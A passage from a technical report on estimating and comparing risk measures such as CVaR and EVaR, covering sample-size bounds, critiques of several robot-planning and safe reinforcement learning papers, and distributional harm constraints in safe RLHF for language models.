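However, the policy now needs a memory. Put a price λ on the exponential term and add it to the travel time. If the robot has already done damage y, what remains to minimise is

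$$E[\text{time left}]+\lambda\,e^{t(y-d)}\,E\big[e^{t\cdot\text{damage left}}\big].$$

When the planner minimises only the exponential, the factor $e^{ty}$ from the damage so far, y, cancels, so a pure ERM policy can ignore past damage. The factor doesn't cancel when travel time also counts. With t = 0.058, a robot that has already scraped the pillar once gives further damage 1.8 times the weight, so it should drive more cautiously for the rest of the trip. The planner therefore has to add the damage so far to the state, as with CVaR. For a fixed t, the problem is then to minimise expected time subject to one limit on an expectation, which linear programming can solve. The front of ERM policies is not enough, because it contains the policies that minimise risk and not those that trade it against time.

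The best constrained policy may also have to be random. At α = 0.05 the short path has a CVaR of 46, so a limit of 30 rules out always taking it. A robot that randomly takes the short path on 55.6 percent of trips has a CVaR of 30, and its average trip falls from 60 seconds to 37.8. With an EVaR limit of 50, the robot can take the short path on only 3.1 percent of trips.

Few owners would find this reassuring, because once the coin has chosen the short path, the robot sets off on a trip with a CVaR of 46. This is time inconsistency again. A nested CVaR that counts the toss as the first step gives 46, so the policy fails the constraint. Grand-Clément adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, which may be hard to explain to the people who use the system. An owner who objects can require a policy without coin tosses and accept the slower trips.

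The planner should compute the risk of the finished policy separately, from the distribution of its total cost. Because the policy is fixed, this calculation doesn't exchange a minimum with a maximum, so it would catch the error in the tail-level decomposition. The check takes little computation compared with the search, and it works for any policy, including one produced by reinforcement learning without a dynamic program.

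## Estimating the measures from data

Often the planner doesn't know the distribution of a policy's total cost and has only a record of n runs, from the real robot or a simulator. The simplest approach treats the record as the distribution and gives every run a probability of 1/n. The plug-in expectation is then the average cost, the plug-in CVaR is the average over the worst αn runs (counting part of a run if necessary), and the plug-in EVaR is

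$$\widehat{\text{EVaR}}_\alpha=\inf_{t>0}\frac1t\ln\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{tx_i}\Big).$$

These estimates come in the usual order because an equally weighted sample is a probability distribution. The order therefore holds even when the sample is misleading. For example, a hundred runs without a collision give an estimate of 0 for all three measures, even if collisions are possible.

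Suppose the warehouse robot drives the short path 100 times and scrapes the pillar 8 times. The estimates at α = 0.05 then depend on how many of the 100 trips end in a crash, which has a true probability of 0.02 per trip:

| Crashes in the record | Probability of that number | Expectation | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 28 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 46 | 86.7 |
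| 3 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 64 | 92.9 |

The row with two crashes happens to show the true values. A CVaR limit of 30 should rule out the short path, but in a test of 100 trips the path would pass whenever the record has fewer than two crashes, which happens 40 percent of the time. Under the limits calibrated earlier, 19 for CVaR and 68.6 for EVaR, the path passes with either measure only if the record has no crashes, which happens 13 percent of the time.

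The plug-in EVaR can't exceed the largest cost in the record, so it is finite even for the Pareto cost with mean 1 and tail index 3, whose true EVaR is infinite. A planner may still notice that the estimate keeps growing as runs are added. With 100 runs, the largest cost is typically about 3.5, and the estimate can't exceed that. With a million runs, the largest cost is typically about 75, which makes the plug-in EVaR at α = 0.05 at least 16.

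If α is at most 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the worst run makes up the whole tail. The CVaR and EVaR estimates then both equal the sample maximum, so the choice between them doesn't affect the result. This happens at α = 0.05 with 20 runs or fewer, and at α = 0.001 with 1,000 or fewer.

### Estimates that are too low on average

*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) proves that the plug-in estimate of the entropic risk measure (ERM) is too low on average unless the cost is constant. The sample average of exp(tX) is unbiased, but the ERM takes its logarithm, which is concave, so the bias follows from Jensen's inequality. The plug-in estimate of EVaR has the same downward bias because EVaR is concave in the distribution, as *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* points out.

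The bias can be large for rare harms. For example, if a collision indicator has probability 0.01 and α = 0.05, the true EVaR is 0.77, but the plug-in EVaR averages 0.52 over all possible records of 100 runs. The plug-in CVaR averages 0.1999, against a true value of 0.2. The bias is larger for EVaR because 37 percent of the records contain no collision and give an estimate of 0, and the estimates from the other records can't exceed 1, which is too low to bring the average up to 0.77.

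Sadana and colleagues give an insurance example in which the loss has a light tail and a mean of 2.4. They drew between 50 and 500 losses, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated the risk even with 500 losses. This can happen despite the light tail because exp(tX) can have a heavy tail when X does not. In their most risk-averse case, t = 2, the standard error of the sample average of exp(tX) is larger than its mean until the sample reaches about 200 million losses.

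To correct the bias, they fit a distribution to the data, draw many artificial samples from it, and measure how far the plug-in estimate typically falls short of the fitted distribution's own ERM. They then add this shortfall to the original estimate. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit didn't correct enough, so they use fitting methods that emphasize the tail. They also warn of a further bias when a planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, because that plan's record is probably luckier than average. Estimating the chosen plan's risk from fresh runs removes this bias.

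### How many clean runs a limit needs

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, we can work out how much a clean record proves. If the collision probability were p, the chance of n independent runs without a collision would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject p with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

The table applies this to the collision probabilities that the four constraints permit at d = 0.2 and α = 0.05.

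| Constraint | Permitted probability | Runs needed if none has a collision | Runs needed if one has a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.2 | 14 | 22 |
| VaR | 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| CVaR | 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| EVaR | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 115 million | about 182 million |

The runs must also resemble the robot's actual work. A team could do 299 trips in an afternoon, but 115 million trips of 20 seconds each would take one robot 73 years of nonstop driving. Strictly speaking, changing the robot's software partway through would restart the count.

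A robot must be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass such a test. A robot with a collision probability of 0.005, half of what the CVaR constraint allows, has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trips without a collision. A robot would need a collision probability of about 1 in 5,800 to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

As trips without damage accumulate, the upper bound on CVaR also falls faster than the upper bound on EVaR. After 10,000 trips without damage, the probability of damage is at most 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence. If damage can't exceed 100, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.6, but the EVaR could still be 45.

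A strict EVaR limit on a rare event therefore usually rests on a model, because trials can't verify it. Engineers might argue, for example, that a collision requires two independent safeguards to fail, each with probability 1.6 in 10,000. They could support each figure with about 18,600 failure-free trials of that safeguard. Independence would remain an assumption, and a power cut that disables both safeguards could make the true probability of a collision thousands of times higher.

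### The error in CVaR

Costs with many possible values leave more evidence than yes/no harms, but CVaR still depends mainly on the αn worst runs. For large samples, the standard error of the plug-in CVaR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt n}\,\text{sd}\big[(X-\text{VaR}_\alpha)^+\big],$$

where sd is the standard deviation. The next table gives the number of runs that brings this error down to 0.1 for two costs with a standard deviation of 1.

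| Estimate | Normal cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 610 | 3,900 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 2,100 | 19,900 |
| CVaR at 0.001 | 14,400 | 199,900 |

For the exponential cost, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/α. It grows faster with a heavier tail, and the formula doesn't apply if the variance is infinite.

A standard error describes typical mistakes. A safety case may need an upper limit that fails with only a small, stated probability δ. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, give one in a form that is easy to interpret. With probability at least 1 − δ,

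$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,b,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound assumes independent runs, a known maximum cost b, and δ below 0.5, but nothing about the shape of the distribution. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the fraction of sampled runs at or below any given cost can be from the true probability. With the stated confidence, the true distribution is no worse than the record would be if a share ε of its probability were moved from the lowest-cost runs to b. The right-hand side is the CVaR of that altered record.

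If ε is at least α, the moved probability fills the whole tail and the bound is b. At 95 percent confidence and α = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 600 runs. If the robot's record matches the true probabilities exactly and the worst possible bill is 100, the CVaR bound is 100 after 1,000 trips, 68 after 10,000 and 48 after a million. The true CVaR is 46. EVaR is also monotone, so the altered record's EVaR is an upper bound on the true EVaR. After 10,000 trips, this bound is 93.9.

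Pariente and Indelman show that their bound is equivalent to one that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019. They describe it as tighter than Brown's 2007 bound, which requires a continuous cost, but whether it is tighter depends on α. At α = 0.5 it is much tighter, but at α = 0.001 it takes about 1.5 million runs to improve on b, whereas the error term in Brown's bound falls below the full range of the cost after about 20,500 runs. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) similarly calls the 2019 bound very sharp in practice but sub-optimal in its dependence on α.

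If nobody knows a maximum cost, the planner needs another assumption about the tail. The CVaR bounds in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) cover unbounded costs but assume that the tail is at least as light as a normal or an exponential tail. For the reasons given earlier, data can't establish whether that assumption holds.

### Replacing an expensive simulator

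The same argument works when the error comes from a simplified model instead of a small sample. Pariente and Indelman study robots that must infer their state from noisy sensors, a problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Such a robot plans by simulating many possible futures, which is slow if the sensor model is complicated. They replace that model with a simpler one and use ε to bound the resulting change in the probability that the total cost stays below any given amount. Sampling error adds to ε.

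In three simulated tasks, replacing a mixture of normal distributions with a single normal made the bounds 21 times faster to compute when the robot navigates, 9 times faster when it chases an opponent, and 8 times faster when it pushes an object. In all three, the bounds separated a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one.

The guarantees behind this separation are weaker than they look in the plots. For the dangerous sequences, ε was 0.38, 0.52 and 0.24, and most of the tests used α = 0.5. In the chasing task ε exceeds α, so the bounds are the smallest and largest costs in the simulated sample. When the largest sampled cost is used in place of the true maximum, the upper bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about (1 − δ)(1 − ε), which is 0.46 for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.52.

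The paper could halve each ε and get tighter bounds that still hold. Its ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sensor models' densities, and the probability of any single event can differ by at most half that sum. Halving would bring the chasing task's ε back below α = 0.5, but at a more typical safety level such as 0.05, even the halved values would be too large.

### The scenario method

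Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, bound both CVaR and EVaR using only the largest cost in the record and a known maximum b. The user chooses a small probability ε and a confidence γ, and then makes at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

independent runs. With confidence γ, a new run exceeds the largest recorded cost m with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this takes 299 runs, as in the collision table. Since the cost is otherwise at most m, its expectation is at most (1 − ε)m + εb.

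CVaR and EVaR are both minima, over auxiliary variables, of the expectation of a transformed cost. The method applies the same bound to the transformed cost and then minimises. For both measures, the result is the risk of a cost that equals m with probability 1 − ε and b with probability ε. The published proof bounds the expectation for each fixed choice of the auxiliary variables, which alone doesn't justify minimising after the data are collected. The result still holds for CVaR and EVaR because both transformations increase with the cost, so if m is large enough, the bound holds for every choice at once.

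If the warehouse robot completes 299 trips without damage and the largest possible bill is 100, the method bounds the CVaR at α = 0.05 by 20 and the EVaR by 77. If the record contains a single crash, m and b are both 100, so both bounds are 100 however many good trips follow. The method therefore suits systems that the team expects to pass without a serious accident. For a robot that occasionally has its worst possible accident, the bound based on the whole record is better.

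Akella and colleagues tested the method on three simulated wheeled robots. Each had 30 seconds to get within 0.1 metres of its goal, and all had to stay at least 0.15 metres apart. A score summarised the safety margin and the distance to the goals. Its worst possible value was −0.1, and the cost was minus the score. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and 95 percent confidence, the method needs 149 runs. Across 50 repetitions, every CVaR and EVaR bound was at or above a reference value from 20,000 runs.

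The CVaR bounds looked tighter than the EVaR bounds, which Akella and colleagues think may reflect EVaR's greater conservatism. In the two-outcome form, this conservatism appears as a larger weight on the assumed maximum b. With these settings, b has a weight of 0.735 in the EVaR bound and 0.2 in the CVaR bound, where the largest observed cost has the other 0.8. The EVaR bound therefore depends mostly on b, which the engineers chose before any runs.

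To keep the bounds from equalling b whatever the data, ε must be less than α. Akella and colleagues recommend choosing ε below 1 − γ for this purpose, but with α = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, their rule would allow ε = 0.02, and both bounds would equal b.

### Finding the option with the lowest EVaR

A planner may want to find the safest of several options without certifying any of them. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which trying an option, or "arm", produces a random cost between 0 and 1. The algorithm must identify the arm with the lowest EVaR in as few tries as possible, with an error probability of at most δ.

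The paper gives a lower bound on the expected number of tries and an algorithm that attains it in the limit as δ shrinks. In every round, the algorithm treats its record of each arm's results as that arm's true distribution, computes the best way to divide further tries among the arms, and moves its sampling towards that division. It stops when the data would be too unlikely if any arm other than the one that looks best were the best. The main text contains proofs but no experiments.

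The lower bound shows how many tries it can take to confirm that an arm is safe. Suppose one arm always has cost 0 and the other always has cost 0.2. After any number of tries, we still can't rule out a small chance that the first arm has a cost of 1. At α = 0.05, a chance of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough to raise its EVaR to 0.2. Each try with cost 0 is therefore almost no evidence against this possibility, and with δ = 0.05 the bound requires an expected 62 million tries. For CVaR the chance would have to be 0.01, and the same kind of calculation gives about 160 tries. Limiting the possible distributions, for instance to one family, would reduce these numbers, but it would also reintroduce modelling assumptions.

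### Extrapolating beyond the data

When the tail level is so small that almost no run reaches it, a planner can fit a curve to the moderately bad runs and extend it. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use a version called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a high threshold u.
2. Record by how much each run above u exceeds it.
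3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, with shape ξ and scale σ, to these excesses.
4. Put ξ, σ and the share of runs above u into a formula for the CVaR.

With s = P(X > u)/α, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big),$$

and for ξ = 0 it becomes u + σ(1 + ln s). The justification is a theorem that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over u approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises towards the largest possible cost. The formula also requires ξ below 1, so that the CVaR is finite, and a VaR above u. Fitting ξ and σ by matching the mean and variance of the excesses requires ξ below ½.

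Suppose the planner wants to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.001 from 1,000 runs, and the cost is again Pareto with mean 1 and tail index 3. The plug-in estimate is the largest cost in the record, typically about 7.5, but the true CVaR is 10. Extrapolation uses more of the data, namely the roughly 100 runs that exceed u = 1.44, which the cost exceeds with probability 0.1. With the true shape ξ = ⅓, the formula gives 10, but a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.13. If ξ is off by one standard error and the mean excess stays the same, the formula gives 7.6 or 13.9.

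The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, the theorem may not yet describe the excesses, and if it is too high, few excesses remain. Davar and colleagues test how well the distribution fits at several thresholds with an automatic procedure, and use the plug-in CVaR if the distribution fits at none of them. Even a good fit is only weak evidence about the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) addresses a separate problem, bias in the CVaR estimate.

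Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks and tested it on offsetting the losses from a sold option in a market with rare, sudden price jumps. They trained one network to minimise the plug-in CVaR at α = 0.001 and another to minimise the extrapolated version. On 100,000 ordinary simulated markets, both had an average error of −1.31 (a gain). On 3,000 markets drawn from the worst 0.1 percent for the option's seller, the average loss was 17.49 for the plug-in network and 10.03 for the other. The largest losses were 114 and 84, respectively.

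The advantage persisted when they varied the training set from 50,000 to 400,000 markets. But the extreme markets were those with the largest payoff on the option, which aren't necessarily the ones where each network loses most. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two networks had about the same CVaR, the measure both were trained to reduce. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore warn against reading the advantage in extreme markets as an equally large reduction in overall risk.

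Extrapolation is much less useful for EVaR, which is infinite whenever the fitted ξ is above 0. If ξ is below 0, the fitted curve ends at a maximum cost of u + σ/|ξ|. EVaR is sensitive to this endpoint, which lies beyond the data and is hard to estimate.

No curve can predict a collision from a record that contains only zeros. The team can instead record a continuous quantity, such as how close the robot came to the pillar on each trip. Near misses then supply the excesses, and the fitted tail gives an estimate of the collision probability. This works only if collisions happen in the same way as near misses, but more severely. For example, a record of the robot drifting a few centimetres contains no information about crashes caused by a wheel falling off.

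## Testing whether the stricter measure gives safer plans

Moving a constraint from CVaR to EVaR, at the same level and limit, rules out at least as many plans as before. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will fail less often, because the order compares the expectation, CVaR and EVaR of a single plan, while a planner uses one of these measures to compare several plans.

Suppose we compare two plans at α = 0.05. Plan A has a 1 percent chance of a failure with a loss of 10, and plan B has a 4 percent chance of a failure with a loss of 3.

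| Plan | Failure probability | Cost of a failure | Expectation | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| B | 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The order holds in each row. A is better by expectation and CVaR, but B is better by EVaR, even though B fails four times as often. EVaR's risk envelope is wide enough to raise the probability of failure to 0.77 for A and 0.97 for B, so the size of the failure matters more than its rarity. CVaR can multiply a probability by at most 20, which raises the probability of failure to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so A still benefits from failing rarely.

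The same thing can happen with a constraint. Suppose A is faster than B and the limit is 3. Under a CVaR constraint both plans qualify, and the planner picks A. Under an EVaR constraint only B qualifies. Switching to the stricter measure therefore raises the failure rate from 1 to 4 percent, the expected cost from 0.10 to 0.12 and the CVaR from 2.0 to 2.4. All three measures of B are still within the limit, which is all the constraint guarantees. EVaR is the only one of the three measures on which the new plan can never be worse than the old one. If the old plan had met the EVaR limit, the planner would have kept it. If it hadn't, its EVaR was above the limit, and the new plan's EVaR is within it.

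Whether B is the safer plan depends on what the costs stand for. If 10 is a broken leg and 3 is a bruise, many people would choose B. If they are repair bills, A is cheaper in the long run and fails less often. A test that only counts failures would show B failing four times as often. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 420 runs of each plan give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in failure rate. Detecting that B has the higher CVaR takes about 26,000 runs of each.

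### A rover on four maps

In 2021 Ahmadi and colleagues compared the three measures on a simulated rover, in a separate experiment from the shortest-path one described earlier. The maps were square grids with 10, 15, 20 or 30 cells to a side, and a random quarter of the cells were obstacles. At each step the rover picked one of eight directions. It moved as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slipped to another adjacent cell. Hitting an obstacle cost 10, reaching the goal cost nothing, and any other cell cost 2 for fuel. Costs were discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The planner minimised the nested risk of the total cost, subject to a fuel budget.

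To test the policies, they added 3, 6, 9 or 12 single-cell obstacles, depending on the size of the grid. Each obstacle moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.3. They ran each policy 100 times and counted a run as a failure if the rover hit something. The last column gives the total for the four grids.

| Measure and tail level | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 | Failures in 400 runs |
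|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 11 | 23 | 33 | 41 | 108 |
| CVaR at 0.7 | 8 | 18 | 19 | 32 | 77 |
| EVaR at 0.7 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 42 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 22 | 43 |
| EVaR at 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 |

Ahmadi and colleagues concluded that CVaR and especially EVaR seem more reliable than the expectation for planning under uncertainty. At 0.2, both measures beat the expectation by more than two standard errors on every grid, though CVaR only just does so on the smallest (11 failures against 3). At 0.7 the evidence for CVaR is weaker, because it beats the expectation by more than the noise only on the 20 × 20 grid.

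The evidence that EVaR beats CVaR at the same level is mixed. Only the two gaps on the largest grid, 32 against 12 and 22 against 10, exceed two standard errors. Each of the other six could easily be due to chance. The eight comparisons together are stronger evidence, because EVaR had fewer failures in all of them. If the measures were equally good, the chance that either one would have fewer failures in all eight is less than 1 in 100.

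But an owner can't choose a measure from the comparison at equal levels alone, because the owner can also change the level. EVaR at 0.7 had 42 failures in 400 runs, and CVaR at 0.2 had 43. The difference between those two is within the noise on every grid, though the largest difference, 12 failures against 22, favours EVaR. So in these simulations, an owner with a CVaR constraint at 0.7 could have reduced collisions about as much by lowering α to 0.2 as by switching to EVaR.

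A second version of the experiment points the same way. Here the rover couldn't see the obstacles directly, and it identified a neighbouring obstacle correctly with probability 0.6. Over 200 runs on two grids, the expectation policies failed 52 times, CVaR at 0.7 failed 31 times, CVaR at 0.2 failed 20 times, EVaR at 0.7 failed 16 times and EVaR at 0.2 failed 8 times. (The paper's description gives the smaller level as 0.15, but its results table has 0.2.)

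All 100 runs on a given grid used the same random layout of the main obstacles, so they average only over slips and moved obstacles. The experiment has only four layouts. A rover that did well because its map happened to have a wide corridor would look good in all 100 runs.

The moved obstacles also test something outside EVaR's guarantee, which covers errors in the slip probabilities but not changes in which cells are dangerous. EVaR probably did well here because its policies generally stayed further from obstacles, a tendency Ahmadi and colleagues noticed in the crowded parts of the largest map.

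### Values that are out of order

The optimiser also reported the smallest risk that it could find for each problem:

| Measure and tail level | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 9.12 | 12.53 | 19.93 | 27.30 |
| CVaR at 0.7 | 12.04 | 14.83 | 20.19 | 34.95 |
| EVaR at 0.7 | 14.53 | 16.36 | 29.89 | 54.13 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 14.45 | 17.82 | 25.63 | 44.83 |
| EVaR at 0.2 | 18.03 | 21.10 | 24.08 | 63.04 |

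These values violate the usual order on the 20 × 20 grid, although Ahmadi and colleagues write that they satisfy it. The EVaR at α = 0.2 is 24.08, below the CVaR of 25.63 at the same level. It is also below the EVaR of 29.89 at α = 0.7, although a smaller α cannot lower EVaR.

The theorem is safe, because the entries for CVaR and EVaR are lower bounds on the true values. The planner looks for the largest function V that satisfies, in every state s and for every action a,

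$$V(s)\ \le\ c(s,a)+\lambda f(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho\big(V(S')\big),$$

where c is the cost, f the fuel, λ a price on fuel, γ the discount factor and S′ the next state. Any V that satisfies these inequalities lies at or below the smallest achievable risk of the combined cost. Subtracting the price of the whole fuel budget then gives a lower bound for the original problem. With the expectation, the inequalities form a linear program and the bound is exact. With CVaR or EVaR the problem isn't convex, and the solver finds a local solution that may be well short of the largest V.

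An entry of 24.08 therefore means "at least 24.08", and these lower bounds need not be in the same order as the true values. By the theorem, the true EVaR at 0.2 is no lower than the true EVaR at 0.7, which is at least 29.89, so the entry of 24.08 is at least 5.8 too low. This also matters for the failure counts, because the rover's policy is computed from V. If V is far from the true values, the policy that gave the failure count of 7 may not be the one that minimises EVaR.

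The fuel budget probably had no effect. If each cell uses 2 units of fuel, the discounted total can't exceed 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. The budgets were 50, 10, 200 and 600. Only the budget of 10 could rule out a path, and it looks like a misprint, since the other budgets rise with the size of the grid. The experiment therefore compares the measures as objectives and gives little evidence about their use in constraints.

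It also doesn't show how much the caution raises the expected cost, because each row of the table reports a different risk measure. An EVaR of 63.04 beside an expectation of 27.30 doesn't mean that the EVaR route used more than twice as much fuel. To compare the two, we would need the expected cost of the EVaR policy, which the paper doesn't give.

Computing time wasn't a large obstacle. On a laptop, the expectation took between 0.8 and 2.4 seconds, while CVaR and EVaR took between 4.8 and 15.3 seconds. At the same level and on the same grid, the times for CVaR and EVaR differed by no more than about a second.

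### Learned controllers with a CVaR constraint

More recent tests train neural networks by trial and error instead of solving for a plan. The usual method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises when the average cost of recent episodes exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) replaces that average with the CVaR of the recent costs.

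Suppose that eight of the last ten episodes had a cost of 10 and two had a cost of 60. The mean is 20, so with a limit of 25 the usual method lowers the penalty weight on cost. SL-SAC compares the limit with the CVaR instead. At α = 0.5 the CVaR is the mean of the worst five episodes, which is 30, so SL-SAC raises the weight. Because the CVaR is never below the mean, SL-SAC always raises the weight at least as fast as the usual method, or lowers it no faster. It also trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost, and trains the controller to reduce the CVaR of that distribution.

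Keswani and colleagues tested it on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated control problems. In six of them a simulated body has to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in four a small vehicle has to avoid hazards or walls. The cost limit was 25 in every task. They trained each method five times from different random starts and evaluated it on 30 episodes. The baselines were four methods that constrain expected cost and an older one, WCSAC, that constrains CVaR. Both CVaR methods used α = 0.5.

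The next table gives the mean return, with the mean cost in brackets. The first column of results shows the best of the four expected-cost methods for each task, excluding any with a mean cost over 25. This baseline is generous because nobody would know beforehand which of the four to pick.

| Task | Best expected-cost method | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,823 (4.6) | 2,846 (10.6) | 3,104 (3.6) |
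| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,777 (7.2) | 2,814 (0.0) | 2,828 (0.0) |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,873 (23.6) | 2,705 (29.1) | 3,004 (5.1) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 21.2 (15.4) | 18.2 (16.3) | 13.1 (2.4) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,428 (0.2) | 2,995 (7.2) | 5,184 (0.0) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 935 (18.6) | 1,040 (15.4) | 1,293 (12.5) |
| Car, circle | 28.4 (11.3) | 17.0 (15.8) | 17.7 (8.9) |
| Car, goal | 23.9 (21.5) | 10.3 (6.8) | 22.2 (10.1) |
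| Point, circle | 69.6 (4.0) | 36.4 (10.7) | 46.7 (19.2) |
| Point, goal | 16.4 (17.4) | 5.5 (3.2) | 11.0 (16.9) |

SL-SAC kept its mean cost within the limit on all ten tasks, while the four expected-cost methods exceeded it in 14 of their 40 results. SL-SAC also had the highest return on four of the speed-limit tasks, so the extra safety does not seem to have reduced return there. On the four vehicle tasks, its return was lower than the best expected-cost method's, by 7 percent for the car heading to a goal and by 33 to 38 percent for the others. On the point-circle task, three of the four expected-cost methods had both a higher return and a lower cost than SL-SAC.

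SL-SAC's cost was 19.2 ± 20.2 on the point-circle task and 12.5 ± 23.4 on the hopper task. These costs are too uncertain to support the claim that SL-SAC is within the limit on either task.

Mean cost is also not well suited to this comparison. An expected-cost method that works properly should end up near 25, because it has no reason to give up reward once it meets its limit. A CVaR method's lower mean cost may only show that its constraint is stricter, which already follows from the order of the measures. A fairer test would lower the expected-cost limit until both methods had the same mean cost, then compare their tails and returns. Keswani and colleagues gave every method the same limit and reported only mean costs, so a reader can't tell how well the method controlled the tail, as it was meant to.

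SL-SAC also differs from the other methods in ways unrelated to risk. It trains six networks instead of two to estimate reward, and adds noise to keep them different from each other. A version with two networks still did well. Comparing WCSAC with an expected-cost method comes closer to isolating the effect of the risk measure, because both are built on the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. WCSAC had the lower mean cost on eight of the ten tasks. Its return was higher on five tasks and lower on the other five, including the humanoid task, where it was about 40 percent lower.

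The cleanest evidence comes from Keswani and colleagues, who ran SL-SAC with α set to 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 means the expected cost. Smaller values gave lower average costs during training, and with α = 1 the cost was often near or above the limit. Returns stayed competitive throughout. However, these results come from training curves, which again don't show tail costs.

A level of 0.5 is also lax. If the tail is exponential, a controller whose CVaR equals the limit of 25 still exceeds 25 in 18 percent of episodes. Keswani and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but their formula uses 1 − α where it should use the tail mass α. This error would change the bound at any level other than 0.5.

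Another experiment used a driving simulator in which each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.1 per episode. Every method finished above the limit, and SL-SAC had the lowest average cost. A stricter constraint can't make a task feasible. When no policy that the method can learn meets the limit, training keeps increasing the weight on the cost, and the result depends on when training stops.

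### Language models and the worst replies

A language model that is harmless on average may also give a few very harmful replies. Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human preferences to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score under a limit.

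Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a comparison of whole distributions. They sort the harm scores of the new model's replies from lowest to highest, do the same for a reference model, and compare the two lists position by position. If the new model's score is no higher at any position, its harm is stochastically smaller than the reference model's, and every measure in this report agrees that it is at least as safe. The constraint they use is weaker, and requires

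$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)^+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where Q(q) is the score at position q in the sorted list, κ is the required improvement and w is a set of weights. Equal weights correspond to the expectation. Putting all the weight on the worst 10 percent corresponds to CVaR at α = 0.1, which the paper writes as 0.9.

This constraint adds up the gains at positions where the new model is better and ignores the losses where it is worse. Suppose κ is 10 and the weights are equal. A model that improves the best 90 percent of replies by 12 points passes, with a total of 10.8, even if it makes the worst 10 percent more harmful by 50 points. Chittepu and colleagues prove a reduction in the matching risk measure only for cases where no position gets worse or the losses are smaller than κ. They report that these losses typically shrink towards zero in training.

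The experiments used a model with three billion parameters, trained three times for each version, and measured the share of replies that the harm-scoring model judged safe. All versions were also tested on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. There, a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two replies was less harmful. The HarmBench columns compare each version with Safe RLHF, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

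| Version | Safe replies, % | HarmBench wins, % | HarmBench losses, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55 | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93 | | |
| Equal weights | 92 ± 5 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| VaR | 88 ± 10 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 97 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
| Power weights | 96 ± 1 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| Exponential weights | 96 ± 1 | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |

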